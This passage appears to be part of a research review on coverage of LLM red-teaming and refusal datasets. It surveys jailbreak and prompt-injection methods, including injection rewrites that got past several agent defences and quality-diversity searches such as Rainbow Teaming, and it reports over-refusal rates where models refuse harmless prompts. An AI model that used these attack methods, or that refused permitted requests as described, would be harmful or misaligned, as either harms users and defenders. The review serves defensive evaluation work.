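Wei and colleagues also used RACC to choose prompts from a pool, following Zhou and colleagues, who had proposed similar uses for neuron-level criteria. In RACA's version of the first task, a tester has 200 harmful prompts and wants to add useful new ones. Half the candidates are new harmful prompts, 40% are rewordings and 10% are harmless. The tester accepts a candidate if it raises coverage by more than a threshold. The result is the share of accepted prompts that are new and harmful.

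The second task is to pick successful attacks from a pool in which half the attacks succeed. The result is the attack success rate among the selected prompts. The last column below shows the expected result of random choice, which follows from the make-up of the pools.

| RACA's results | Individual average | Compositional average | All six criteria | Neuron-level | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
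| New harmful prompts, SorryBench | 78% | 68% | 70% | 39% | 50% |
| New harmful prompts, ORBench | 58% | 74% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks, SorryBench | 86% | 83% | 83% | 53% | 50% |
| Successful attacks, ORBench | 62% | 69% | 71% | 47% | 50% |

The neuron-level average was the only baseline in both tasks, and the current version of the paper did not add another. Neither version compared against random choice or sentence embeddings. The neuron-level average is a weak baseline, since on SorryBench it did worse than random choice at finding new harmful prompts. RACA's statement that its scores were about twice as high therefore makes the improvement look larger than it is. RACC still beats random choice on average, sometimes by a wide margin, but on Llama-2 with ORBench, the individual average found new harmful prompts at exactly the rate expected from chance.

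A comparison with sentence embeddings would matter more. If the safety directions mostly track subject, clustering embeddings of the same 100 calibration prompts might work about as well and wouldn't require access to the target. Without that comparison, the experiments can't show how much the target's hidden states contribute.

The results for successful attacks also partly follow from the method's design. Wei and colleagues designed the criteria to give higher scores to successful jailbreaks, and RACA favoured successful prompts when choosing the calibration set. The directions and clusters therefore come from prompts similar to the ones the method later has to find. The result is still informative, because the method selects candidates without using their outcomes. On Qwen with SorryBench, every attack it selected using the compositional average succeeded. This is evidence that RACC can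 predict success, but not that it measures how much of the attack space a team has tried. A team that tested a robust model thoroughly could score lower than one that tested a weak model less widely.

### New kinds of harm lower the score

Two further experiments varied the harm categories in the test set. Increasing the number of categories from two to ten raised the compositional average by 71.81%. This is good evidence that RACC responds to how many harmful subjects the test set covers, at least when the calibration set includes them.

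In the other experiment, the compositional average fell by 34.24% for test sets from categories outside the calibration set. Wei and colleagues present this as a strength, since it suggests that RACC measures coverage of the harms a tester has chosen and doesn't just detect jailbreaks in general. This view is reasonable for a developer with a fixed list of harms who wants to check that a test addresses them.

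This is a serious problem for a red team looking for novel failures. Suppose a team calibrates RACC on fraud and harassment, then discovers that the target model will help with an unanticipated kind of sabotage. If the team replaced some of its fraud prompts with sabotage prompts, its score could fall, even though the new prompts exposed a new failure.

The same is true of CBC, which gives credit for prompts far from the known centroids, because a prompt can be far from them for many reasons. Wei and colleagues looked for the ORBench prompt that most increased each criterion on Vicuna. For CBC, it was a harmless question about solo sex. For PCC, it was a harmless question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers, which exceeded the threshold on 24 directions at once and so covered 276 pairs.

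Wei and colleagues interpret the PCC example as a prompt that combines data theft, deception and general harm, and the CBC example as one in a region where safety boundaries are unclear. A simpler explanation is that both prompts mention sensitive subjects. Harmless prompts that sound sensitive may therefore not score as low as Alpaca's everyday instructions. The benchmark's labels are also part of the problem, because both prompts came from the plain set, which is supposed to contain only harmful requests.

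The winner for SCC was about harassment, as were 17 of the 20 members of its cluster. This is further evidence that the clusters group prompts by topic, so SCC may confound topic with technique, much as sentence embeddings do.

### Each cluster rests on about three prompts

With 100 calibration prompts and 32 centroids, the average cluster contains 3.1 prompts, and some probably contain only one or two. With so few prompts, replacing a handful could move many of the cluster boundaries. Zymet and colleagues, by comparison, required at least 15 items per cluster in their analysis of successful attacks.

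Small clusters cause a problem for CBC. Suppose that three calibration prompts and one new prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. The centroid is the average of the three calibration prompts, so each of them pulls it closer, and their expected squared distance from it is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/3) = \tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^2$. The new prompt has no influence on the centroid, and its expected squared distance is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/3) = \tfrac{4}{3}\sigma^2$, twice as large. The new prompt is therefore typically about 1.4 times as far from the centroid as a calibration prompt, even though it is of the same kind.

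This matters for AdaRACC, a variant that sets the thresholds automatically. It sets $\delta$ to the mean plus one standard deviation of the calibration prompts' distances from their centroids, within fixed limits. If the same prompts determined the centroids, $\delta$ will tend to be too low, and prompts of a familiar kind will cross the boundary too often.

Wei and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the method doesn't need a large or carefully chosen calibration set. They tested smaller sets on Vicuna with SorryBench. With ten calibration prompts, ordinary harmful prompts added more to the RACC average than jailbreaks did (1.71% against 0.73%), and RACA acknowledges that ten are too few. With 20, jailbreaks added slightly more, but harmless prompts raised the compositional average by 4.09%, more than ordinary harmful prompts (2.56%) or jailbreaks (3.71%).

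Some of the settings in these tests are also impossible as stated. Twenty prompts can't fill 32 clusters. After centring, 100 prompts vary in at most 99 directions, so a test with 128 PCA directions must have used fewer directions or a larger calibration set.

### Jailbreaks often score lower than ordinary prompts

The current version of the paper varies the settings of each criterion on Vicuna. In its tables, ordinary harmful prompts added more coverage than jailbreaks in 29 of the 36 combinations of criterion, fixed setting and benchmark. Jailbreaks added more in four, and three were ties. With 32 clusters on SorryBench, for example, ordinary prompts raised cluster coverage by 12.22% and jailbreaks by 7.09%. On ORBench, the figures were 10.26% and 1.09%. Contrary to these results, the paper states that jailbreaks "consistently and substantially" add more coverage than ordinary harmful prompts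 for the three individual criteria, and that the compositional criteria are similarly stable.

RACA contains almost the same sentence, but about tables that average over all three models. In those tables, the sentence is accurate for the individual criteria, and jailbreaks gained more in 17 of the 18 settings overall. The wording may be left over from that version, in which case the claim may hold for the three-model average but not for Vicuna.

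AdaRACC doesn't restore the expected order. With its automatic thresholds, ordinary prompts gained more in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions were for CBC.

On ORBench, reworded prompts produced larger gains than jailbreaks at all three fixed settings (8.07% versus 4.63% at the default distance), although the text also describes CBC as behaving as expected over moderate settings, with jailbreaks consistently ahead of reworded and harmless prompts. Replacing part of the test set with rewordings should have lowered CBC but raised it by 4.88%. This could happen if even small changes in wording can push a prompt past the boundary.

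Variation between runs may explain some of these conflicts. The paper reports the default configuration for Vicuna on SorryBench in four experiments, and the results should be similar. The figures below are changes in the RACC average. For the last row, they are the averages of the six separate gains.

| Experiment | Add ordinary harmful prompts | Add harmless prompts | Add successful jailbreaks |
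|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | +7.62% | +1.00% | +7.63% |
| Calibration set size | +5.76% | +0.22% | +10.20% |
| Number of PCA directions | +7.65% | +5.01% | +7.94% |
| Criterion settings | +7.51% | +1.32% | +4.53% |

Jailbreaks add over four percentage points more coverage than ordinary harmful prompts in one experiment and three points less in another. Harmless prompts add less than ordinary harmful prompts in all four experiments, so that finding is more reliable, although the gain from harmless prompts varies from 0.22% to 5.01%. The tables have no error bars, and different random samples of prompts could produce differences of this size. Repeating each comparison with many samples would show whether jailbreaks add more.

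Some results support the jailbreak claim. In the same Vicuna tables, replacing some ordinary prompts with jailbreaks raised the scores on all six criteria at the default settings on both benchmarks. On Llama-2 and Qwen, jailbreaks consistently lead in the main comparison.

Wei and colleagues require successful attacks to add more coverage, so the reversal is a failure by their standard, but it is not necessarily a defect in a coverage measure. The prompts that succeed against a model may concentrate on the few subjects it handles badly, while a random sample of harmful prompts spreads over many. A measure of breadth should then give the random sample the higher score.

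Two of the criteria are also uninformative at some settings. When TKFC counts only the strongest direction, its score for Vicuna is 1/64 for every test set on both benchmarks, because the same direction was strongest for every prompt. On Qwen with ORBench, SFC is already about 1.00 for the plain set, so adding prompts can't raise it. A fixed threshold of 5.0 evidently doesn't suit models whose activations differ in scale, which is a good reason to set thresholds from the calibration data, as AdaRACC does.

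### Stated limits and later work

Wei and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they say it is still unknown whether the method works on much larger models or closed ones. They also note that their artificial test sets may not capture every failure a real safety audit would encounter, and that errors or missing categories in the benchmarks would carry over into the scores. They suggest extending the method to new harm categories and other languages.

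The RACC paper cites a separate test for each requirement and two applications as evidence that RACC measures what it is meant to measure. It describes the applications as independent evidence that higher coverage is useful. The applications measure a different outcome from the main experiment, but they use the same benchmarks and calibration method, and neither measures how many kinds of failure the selected prompts expose.

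No later study appears to have built on RACC or tested it independently. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested older criteria on transformer language models and doesn't discuss RACC in its review of earlier work. It found that inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than random noise did. This supports Wei and colleagues' complaint about neuron-level criteria, but it also means outperforming those criteria is a low bar.

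*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) used a more demanding evaluation on a different kind of system, one that looks up passages of text before answering. It proposes a coverage criterion for the lookup step and found that tests chosen by this criterion exposed distinct faults earlier than tests chosen at random. An equivalent study of RACC would select equally large sets of prompts by RACC, by sentence embeddings and at random, run them all against the same target, and count the kinds of failure each set exposes.

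## Can clusters show what red-team and refusal datasets leave out?

A developer can learn more from the individual clusters than from a coverage score, which reduces a dataset to one number. They can list the clusters a dataset missed, read other people's prompts in those clusters, and attack the model with similar ones. The same approach works for refusal datasets, where a gap can make a model too compliant or too cautious.

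### Auditing a dataset against a pool

An audit needs a pool of prompts that is broader than the dataset being checked. The pool can combine several public datasets with logged user prompts or with prompts that a language model generated. The auditor then works through five steps:

1. Remove near-duplicates from the pool and record where each prompt came from.
2. Cluster the pool.
3. Find clusters that contain few or no prompts from the dataset, given its size.
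4. Read a sample of prompts from each of those clusters.
5. Write new prompts of the same kind, run them on the target model, and have a judge assess the responses.

The third step has to allow for chance. If a cluster holds a share $s$ of the rest of the pool, a dataset of $n$ prompts drawn in the same proportions would miss it with probability $(1-s)^n$. A dataset of 500 prompts has a 13% chance of missing a cluster that holds 0.4% of the pool, so it would miss about 13 of 100 such clusters by chance. For a cluster that holds 2% of the pool, the probability is only about 0.004%, so a miss is much more likely to reflect how the dataset was built.

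Reading samples matters because an apparent gap may be only a difference in wording, as when injection templates clustered by benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis also grouped those templates into ten clusters. One consists mainly of 800 templates from the ASB benchmark, and another has 738 templates, mainly from TaskTracker and SEP. Plain commands and added emphasis are the two main techniques in both clusters. An auditor who only counted prompts would conclude that ASB misses the second cluster, even though ASB uses the same main techniques.

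Prioritizing missed clusters that contain prompts from at least two other datasets would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because datasets often include material from each other.

The last step also needs a control. New prompts may succeed just because the model has never trained on them or because their author is skilled. An auditor can check this by writing the same number of new prompts for clusters the dataset already covers. The gap matters if the prompts written for it succeed more often than these control prompts or expose different kinds of failure.

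### Three reasons a region can be empty

A cluster that one dataset misses at least contains prompts from another. Regions that the whole pool leaves empty are harder to interpret.

Some regions may be empty because there is no meaningful text that an encoder would place there. For example, there may be no sensible text halfway between a tax form and a love poem. Two-dimensional maps can also show gaps that don't exist in the full space, because they compress thousands of dimensions into two.

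Other regions contain only harmless text. The region next to a cluster of requests for help making illegal drugs might contain pharmacology homework questions. A red-team dataset loses little by leaving these out, but a refusal dataset may need them.

Finally, the region may contain real attacks that nobody has tried. Distances between vectors can't distinguish this case from the other two, so the auditor has to write new prompts. If none land in the region after many attempts, it may be unreachable, or the auditor may not have thought of the right prompts. If some do land there, a person or a model can decide whether the requests are harmful, and a judge can then decide whether the target's responses are failures.

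Using a model to write the prompts can introduce new gaps. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, found that their generator refused to write questions about some crimes, possibly including the most severe. A region could therefore look unreachable because the generator's safety training stopped it from writing prompts there.

### AttaQ and the search for vulnerable regions

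Researchers have been mapping attacks since at least 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic plotted human-written attacks to find groups of successful ones, and Perez and colleagues clustered successful attacks with k-means.

Kour and colleagues at IBM built on this with AttaQ, a dataset of questions that models should decline to answer. Some questions come from Anthropic's human-written attacks. A language model wrote others from a list of broad concerns. It wrote a third group from a list of 94 criminal offences, after naming about eight actions involved in each.

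Each source left different areas of a two-dimensional map sparsely covered. The human attacks were varied but sparse. The questions based on broad concerns formed tight groups towards the edges. Those based on offences filled the centre but missed subjects that are troubling but not criminal, such as hiding an affair. The human attacks were still the most effective overall, partly because Kour and colleagues had chosen them from attacks that had already worked on another model.

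They also looked for regions where a particular model tends to give harmful answers. They embedded each question, used a separate model to score that model's answer from 0 (most harmful) to 1, and compared four ways of combining the embeddings with the scores. The table shows the average score of the five most harmful clusters each method found, so a lower number means the method isolated a more harmful region.

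| Method | MPT | Flan-UL2 | GPT-NeoXT | Falcon | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster all attacks, then keep the harmful clusters | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Remove failed attacks, then cluster | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Increase the distances around failed attacks (SVFC) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Merge only groups with similar scores (HPC) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

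The first three methods use HDBSCAN. Clustering before filtering out failed attacks can hide a small vulnerable group inside a large cluster that the model mostly handles well. Filtering first can make a region look more vulnerable than it is. If 20 out of 200 similar attacks succeed, only those 20 are clustered, even though the model resisted 90% of the attacks in that region.

HPC starts with every attack in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, unless their harmlessness scores differ too much. The formula for the difference simplifies to

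$$\Delta = \frac{|C_i|\,|C_j|}{|C_i| + |C_j|}\,(\bar h_i - \bar h_j)^2,$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average score in group $C_i$, and $\Delta$ must stay below 0.01. Two single attacks can merge if their scores differ by less than about 0.14, but two groups of ten can merge only if their averages differ by less than about 0.045. The rule becomes stricter as groups grow, which helps explain why HPC produces many small clusters.

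HPC found the most harmful regions for four of the five models. Kour and colleagues also state that HPC's clusters agreed best with the harm labels for every model, but their results show this for all except Flan-UL2, where the simplest method agreed slightly better (0.18 against 0.16).

These comparisons somewhat favour HPC, because it uses the harmlessness scores to form its clusters and because small clusters reach extreme averages more easily than large ones. The evaluation uses the same attacks that formed the clusters, so it doesn't show whether new attacks in those regions would succeed. A map made for one model is also a poor guide to another, because the highest correlation between any two models' scores was only 0.26.

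### Audits that use a taxonomy

Auditors can also label prompts by hand or with a language model and count the prompts under each label. Each label has a name and a definition, so if a label has no prompts, a benchmark designer knows what kind to write next.

Damianakis and Psounis did this for prompt injections using the six classes in PIAtlas. Instruction manipulation changes the command. Structural spoofing imitates a trusted format, obfuscation disguises the text, and social engineering gives the model a reason to comply. Scenario framing changes the model's situation or role, and output coercion dictates the form of its response. The table shows the percentage of templates that use each class.

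| Source | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All 13 benchmarks | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

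Researchers commonly use the first four benchmarks to evaluate defences for agents. Each covers only two to four of the six classes, counting a class as covered if at least 5% of the benchmark's templates use it. AgentDojo and AgentDyn reach four classes only because they have four obfuscated templates between them. A defence that does well on one of these benchmarks may therefore never have been tested against role-play or a forced response format. Two other sources cover all six classes with injections, but they have only 154 and 20 templates.

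The last row comes from a public competition in which people attacked an email assistant that had active defences. They relied far more on structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering than the benchmark designers did. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks under-sample the techniques that adaptive attackers use. The difference is large, but it comes from one competition and one type of application. Most submissions failed, so the percentages reflect what people tried more than what worked.

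Checking classes one at a time can miss missing combinations of them. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes injections by nine properties with two possible values each, such as whether the instruction waits for a condition, whether it is split across several inputs, and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, or 144 in all. Across nine benchmarks, 19 of these combinations (13%) never appeared. The missing combinations were mostly of rarer values, with 15 of them among the 36 that pair two rarer values.

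Clustering the text of the injections would not reveal all of these gaps. For example, whether an injection concerns the same topic as the user's task depends on the task. The same sentence can also be an attack in one setting and a legitimate instruction in another.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether targeted prompts would expose new failures. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo and had a model rewrite each one so that the injection acted only under a stated condition, concerned the user's own task, and altered content without adding or removing actions. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had resisted all 40 original attacks but failed on seven of the rewritten ones (17.5%). It failed on eight with MELON as a defence, three each with PromptArmor and a DeBERTa detector, and one with CaMeL. All four defences had blocked every original attack.

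This is direct evidence that a model can get a perfect score on a test set and still be vulnerable to slightly different attacks. It is weaker evidence that coverage analysis finds these vulnerabilities, because Chang and colleagues chose the three properties based on what AgentDojo's environment could support, not because no benchmark had combined them. They also chose GPT-5.6 Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so any successful variant would look like an improvement. A control group of rewrites without the three properties would show how much the properties contributed.

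Red-team datasets also cover harm categories unevenly. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) classified six of these datasets and found that most prompts concerned violent crime, non-violent crime or sexual content. They also sorted the prompts into 100 finer categories and calculated the entropy of each dataset's distribution across them. If the unit is bits, as the size of the values implies, the six scores are equivalent to an even spread over about 34 to 47 categories, with AttaQ the lowest. Their own dataset, TRIDENT-CORE, scored the equivalent of 74.

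They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on a version of their dataset with added jailbreaks. Its attack success rate was 20% lower than that of the same model trained on WildBreak, the best of the six existing datasets for this purpose. A better balance of harms may have helped, but Wu and colleagues had also kept only the jailbreak prompts that defeated Llama-3.1-8B. Training the model on its known weaknesses could make it more resistant even without a better balance.

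### Finding missing concepts with sparse autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used as a checklist instead of clusters. An SAE learns from a large body of text, so its features, unlike clusters fitted to known prompts, can include concepts that appear in none of the audited datasets. The feature labels also suggest what kind of prompt is missing.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths, reasoning and bias. Using an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, it found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that none of the ten covered. Some of these concerned an assistant explaining its limits or asking for more information. Keeping professional boundaries when asked to role-play, which is relevant to jailbreaks, was among the least-covered concepts.

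However, most features missing from a single benchmark are irrelevant to what it tests, so their absence is not a real gap. Depending on the benchmark, a language model judged 4.9% to 34.5% of concepts to be relevant. English football, for example, was among the best-covered concepts across the ten benchmarks, but a maths test does not need to include it.

Bohacek and colleagues also report that the model performed worst on concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests. The score is the model's benchmark performance on items that activate the concept's feature, and these benchmarks mostly test other abilities, so a low score doesn't mean that the model failed to refuse harmful requests. The model could even have scored low because it declined questions it should have answered. They also warn that a concept can score badly just because it appears in harder questions.

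They suggest writing new test items for the missing concepts but don't do so. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, wrote new training prompts to fill gaps in safety data. They used an SAE with about 65,000 features on layer 30 of Qwen3-8B and proceeded in three steps:

1. A judge model read the features' descriptions and picked those relevant to safety training. The team then checked which of these a sample of existing training prompts never activated.
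2. A language model wrote a plain request for each missing feature, then adversarial versions of it. It also wrote a refusal or a normal answer, depending on whether the request was harmful.
3. The team kept a prompt only if it activated the intended feature.

Their coverage score is the share of target features that at least one prompt activates. It works like cluster coverage but counts features instead of clusters. A small set of these prompts covered nearly all the target features, while random samples of existing data and unguided synthetic safety prompts left substantial gaps. Part of this advantage comes from the third step, which discards any prompt that would not raise coverage of its target. The score measures the training data, not the trained model, so higher coverage alone doesn't show that the model refuses more appropriately.

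*Less is Enough* (2026) finds missing features by comparing two datasets. It found 214 features relevant to detecting toxicity that were present in a set of 8,637 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and red-team data but missing from a synthetic dataset. It kept 200 new examples, about one per missing feature, after discarding candidates that didn't reliably activate those features.

### Refusal datasets have gaps on both sides

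A refusal dataset with gaps among its harmful prompts can leave the model complying with harmful requests. If the gaps are among harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model can learn to refuse a whole subject, which is known as over-refusal. TRIDENT's harmful prompts address only the first problem, since its filter removes any prompt that a safety classifier labels harmless.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied both sides with a policy that refuses requests for political manipulation but answers other political questions. They instructed the target model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse harmful prompts and used its refusals as training data. A second model checked each response. A simple version of this process drops any prompt that doesn't produce an acceptable refusal on the first attempt.

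This removed 8,009 prompts, or 19.88% of the total. They may be among the most useful for training, because the model struggled to refuse them even when told to. An auditor who clusters only the finished dataset could easily miss the loss, since similar prompts may remain in every cluster. Comparing the finished dataset with the original list of prompts would reveal what was removed. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal.

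Training on the more complete harmful data raised the refusal rate for harmful political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75% and cut the average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, it also raised the share of safe prompts that the model refused on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 2% to 74%. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that recovering the dropped prompts gave better final results than leaving them out, so the benefit of recovering them remains unproven.

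The evidence for adding harmless neighbours is stronger. López-Ávila and colleagues generated harmless prompts on the same topics as harmful ones but with a different intent, and added 4,986 of them to the training data. They then tested the model on 1,539 new harmless prompts and 1,539 new harmful ones. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the harmful requests are.

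The responses in the training data matter as well as the prompts. In another experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues kept almost the same harmless prompts but replaced answers from an outside dataset with verified answers from the target model. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. An audit that clustered only the prompts would show almost no difference between the two training sets.

### Choosing harmless prompts near the boundary

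A dataset can contain many harmless prompts but few that are close enough to harmful ones to be useful. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) found this problem in OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are meant to sound alarming. Many of its 80,000 prompts were close to ordinary harmless ones in the models' hidden states, and models rarely refused them.

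Their method, RASS, uses hidden states to find harder examples. It starts with harmful prompts and has a language model rewrite them as harmless prompts that still sound alarming. It then compares a set of harmless prompts that several models refused with a set of harmful ones. The difference between the averages of their hidden states, after compression with PCA, gives a direction $v$ of length 1. Each rewritten prompt $\tau$ receives the score

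$$\text{Score}(\tau) = \frac{(z(\tau) - z(s)) \cdot v}{\lVert z(\tau) - z(s) \rVert},$$

where $s$ is the harmful prompt it came from and $z$ is the compressed hidden state. The score is high if the rewriting moved the prompt in the same direction as the commonly refused harmless prompts. It measures only the direction of the move, so a prompt could in principle score highly even after moving far past the boundary.

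Pan and colleagues filtered out prompts that were still harmful, then selected the 100 highest-scoring prompts for each of 12 categories in each of seven languages. The resulting test set, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts. The table compares English refusal rates on the selected prompts with those on the full pool of rewritten prompts.

| Model | Full pool | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
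| Llama-2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The selection raised refusal rates for every model. The increase was large only for Llama-2, and even there it varied by language. Llama-2 7B refused 61% of the selected prompts in English, but only 16% in Japanese and 1% in Italian.

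Training on the selected prompts helped only slightly. Pan and colleagues trained each model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using either RASS prompts or random prompts from the pool. On MORBench, Llama-2's refusal rate fell from 32.6% to 31.8% with RASS prompts and to 32.3% with random prompts. Qwen2.5 had the largest reduction, on a difficult subset of OR-Bench, where its refusal rate fell from 52.3% to 49.5% with RASS prompts and to 50.8% with random prompts. Across both models and both tests, RASS did better than random selection by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The comparison includes only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether the training also made the models answer harmful prompts more often.

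## How does quality-diversity search fill unexplored cells?

Quality-diversity search divides the possible attacks into cells and looks for the best attack in each, using the attacks it has already found as starting points for finding others. An audit finds gaps once, and someone then has to write prompts to fill them. Quality-diversity search automates both steps and repeats them thousands of times.

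### MAP-Elites step by step

Most versions for red teaming build on an algorithm called MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with the example of designing robots. The user picks a measure of quality, such as speed, and a few descriptors, such as height and weight, then divides each descriptor into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and the archive is the full grid of cells with whatever they contain. The algorithm places some random designs in their cells and then repeats four steps:

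1. Pick a stored solution at random.
2. Make a changed copy of it, known as a mutation.
3. Measure the copy's quality and its descriptors, which determine its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or the copy beats the solution already there. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose a red team sets up a 4 by 4 archive. One descriptor is the harm (fraud, weapons, harassment or privacy violations), and the other is the technique (role-play, encoding, translation or claimed authority). A prompt's quality is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how harmful the target's response is. The archive starts with four prompts: fraud by role-play (0.6), fraud by encoding (0.3), weapons by role-play (0.2) and harassment by claimed authority (0.5).

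| Prompt copied | Where the copy lands | Score | Result | Coverage | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 4/16 = 25% | 1.6 |
| Fraud, role-play | Weapons, role-play | 0.5 | Replaces the prompt with 0.2 | 4/16 = 25% | 1.9 |
| Harassment, authority | Privacy, authority | 0.1 | Fills an empty cell | 5/16 = 31% | 2.0 |
| Weapons, role-play | Fraud, role-play | 0.4 | Discarded, because 0.6 is better | 5/16 = 31% | 2.0 |

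The QD-score measures total quality by adding up the scores in all filled cells. The first copy raised the QD-score because a role-play prompt that worked for fraud also worked for weapons once its subject was changed. A separate search for each cell would not have reused the fraud prompt.

The second copy raised coverage even though the attack barely worked. If a score of 0.5 counts as a success, only three of the 16 cells contain a successful attack.

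### A filled cell may hold a failed attack

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran MAP-Elites on a 25-by-25 grid. A language model scored each prompt on two descriptors: how indirectly it makes its request and how much authority it claims. Two judge models scored each response for harm, and a score above 0.5 counted as harmful. Each search could use up to 15,000 queries.

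| Target | Cells filled | Harmful cells | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 213.2 |

The search covered the most cells on GPT-5-Mini but found no harmful responses there. Total quality is also misleading, because GPT-5-Mini's 452 harmless cells, with an average score of 0.47, add up to more than GPT-OSS-20B's total. The number of cells with a successful attack better summarizes what a search found.

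On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues also tried PAIR, a method in which an attacker model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers. PAIR filled 395 cells, more than MAP-Elites did, but only 73 were harmful, half as many as MAP-Elites found. This shows that a method with higher coverage can find fewer failures.

Munhsi and colleagues suggest that their search's mutations can't fill much of GPT-OSS-20B's grid, which may point to a more complex landscape. But a prompt's cell depends only on its text, so the target can't keep a cell empty by refusing. PAIR also filled at least 168 cells that MAP-Elites missed, so those cells were reachable. The paper's figures need some caution because it reports 173 harmful cells for GCG on Llama-3-8B, but its reported coverage of 7.2% amounts to only 45 cells.

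### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Its archive crossed ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspellings.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the destination cell before rewriting a stored prompt, and it favors cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model, called the mutator, rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style. The search files the result under that cell without checking that it belongs there. Assigning cells this way avoids classifier errors and stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories, but a prompt can end up under a style it doesn't use.

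A judge model then compares the target's responses to the new prompt and the stored one, and the search keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe response in the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because once a prompt has the maximum score, a better prompt can't score higher.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates exclude the attempts that the search discarded. GPT-4, which judged the responses, agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other (81% versus 83%). In a cybersecurity version, an automated evaluator counted every prompt as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94%.

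A full archive can contain many similar prompts. Rainbow Teaming normally discards a new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts' wording overlaps, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search reused its most effective prompts in several cells, which was possible because the categories overlap.

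Samvelyan and colleagues also tested another version, which looks for trivia questions that the target answers wrongly. It filled 97% of the archive's cells, compared with 90% for a baseline that wrote every question from scratch, so reusing earlier finds helped the search reach more cells.

They also used the attacks for safety training. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives, and tested it on the other three, where the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The held-out prompts were an easy test because they came from runs of the same search, aimed at the same cells and the same untrained model as the training prompts. A developer who relied on them alone would have wrongly concluded that nearly all the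 cells were safe.

### What the successors changed

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) stores every prompt that scores above a threshold in each cell, instead of only the best one. On Ministral-8B, Dang and colleagues report 10,418 prompts to Rainbow Teaming's 100, mostly because Rainbow Teaming can't store more than one prompt per cell. A variant of RainbowPlus that also keeps one prompt per cell had a success rate of 95.55%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. Diversity of wording was similar for the two methods, so the comparison shows more effective attacks but not more kinds of attack. Dang and colleagues also used a mutator with three billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the original, which may have weakened their Rainbow Teaming baseline.

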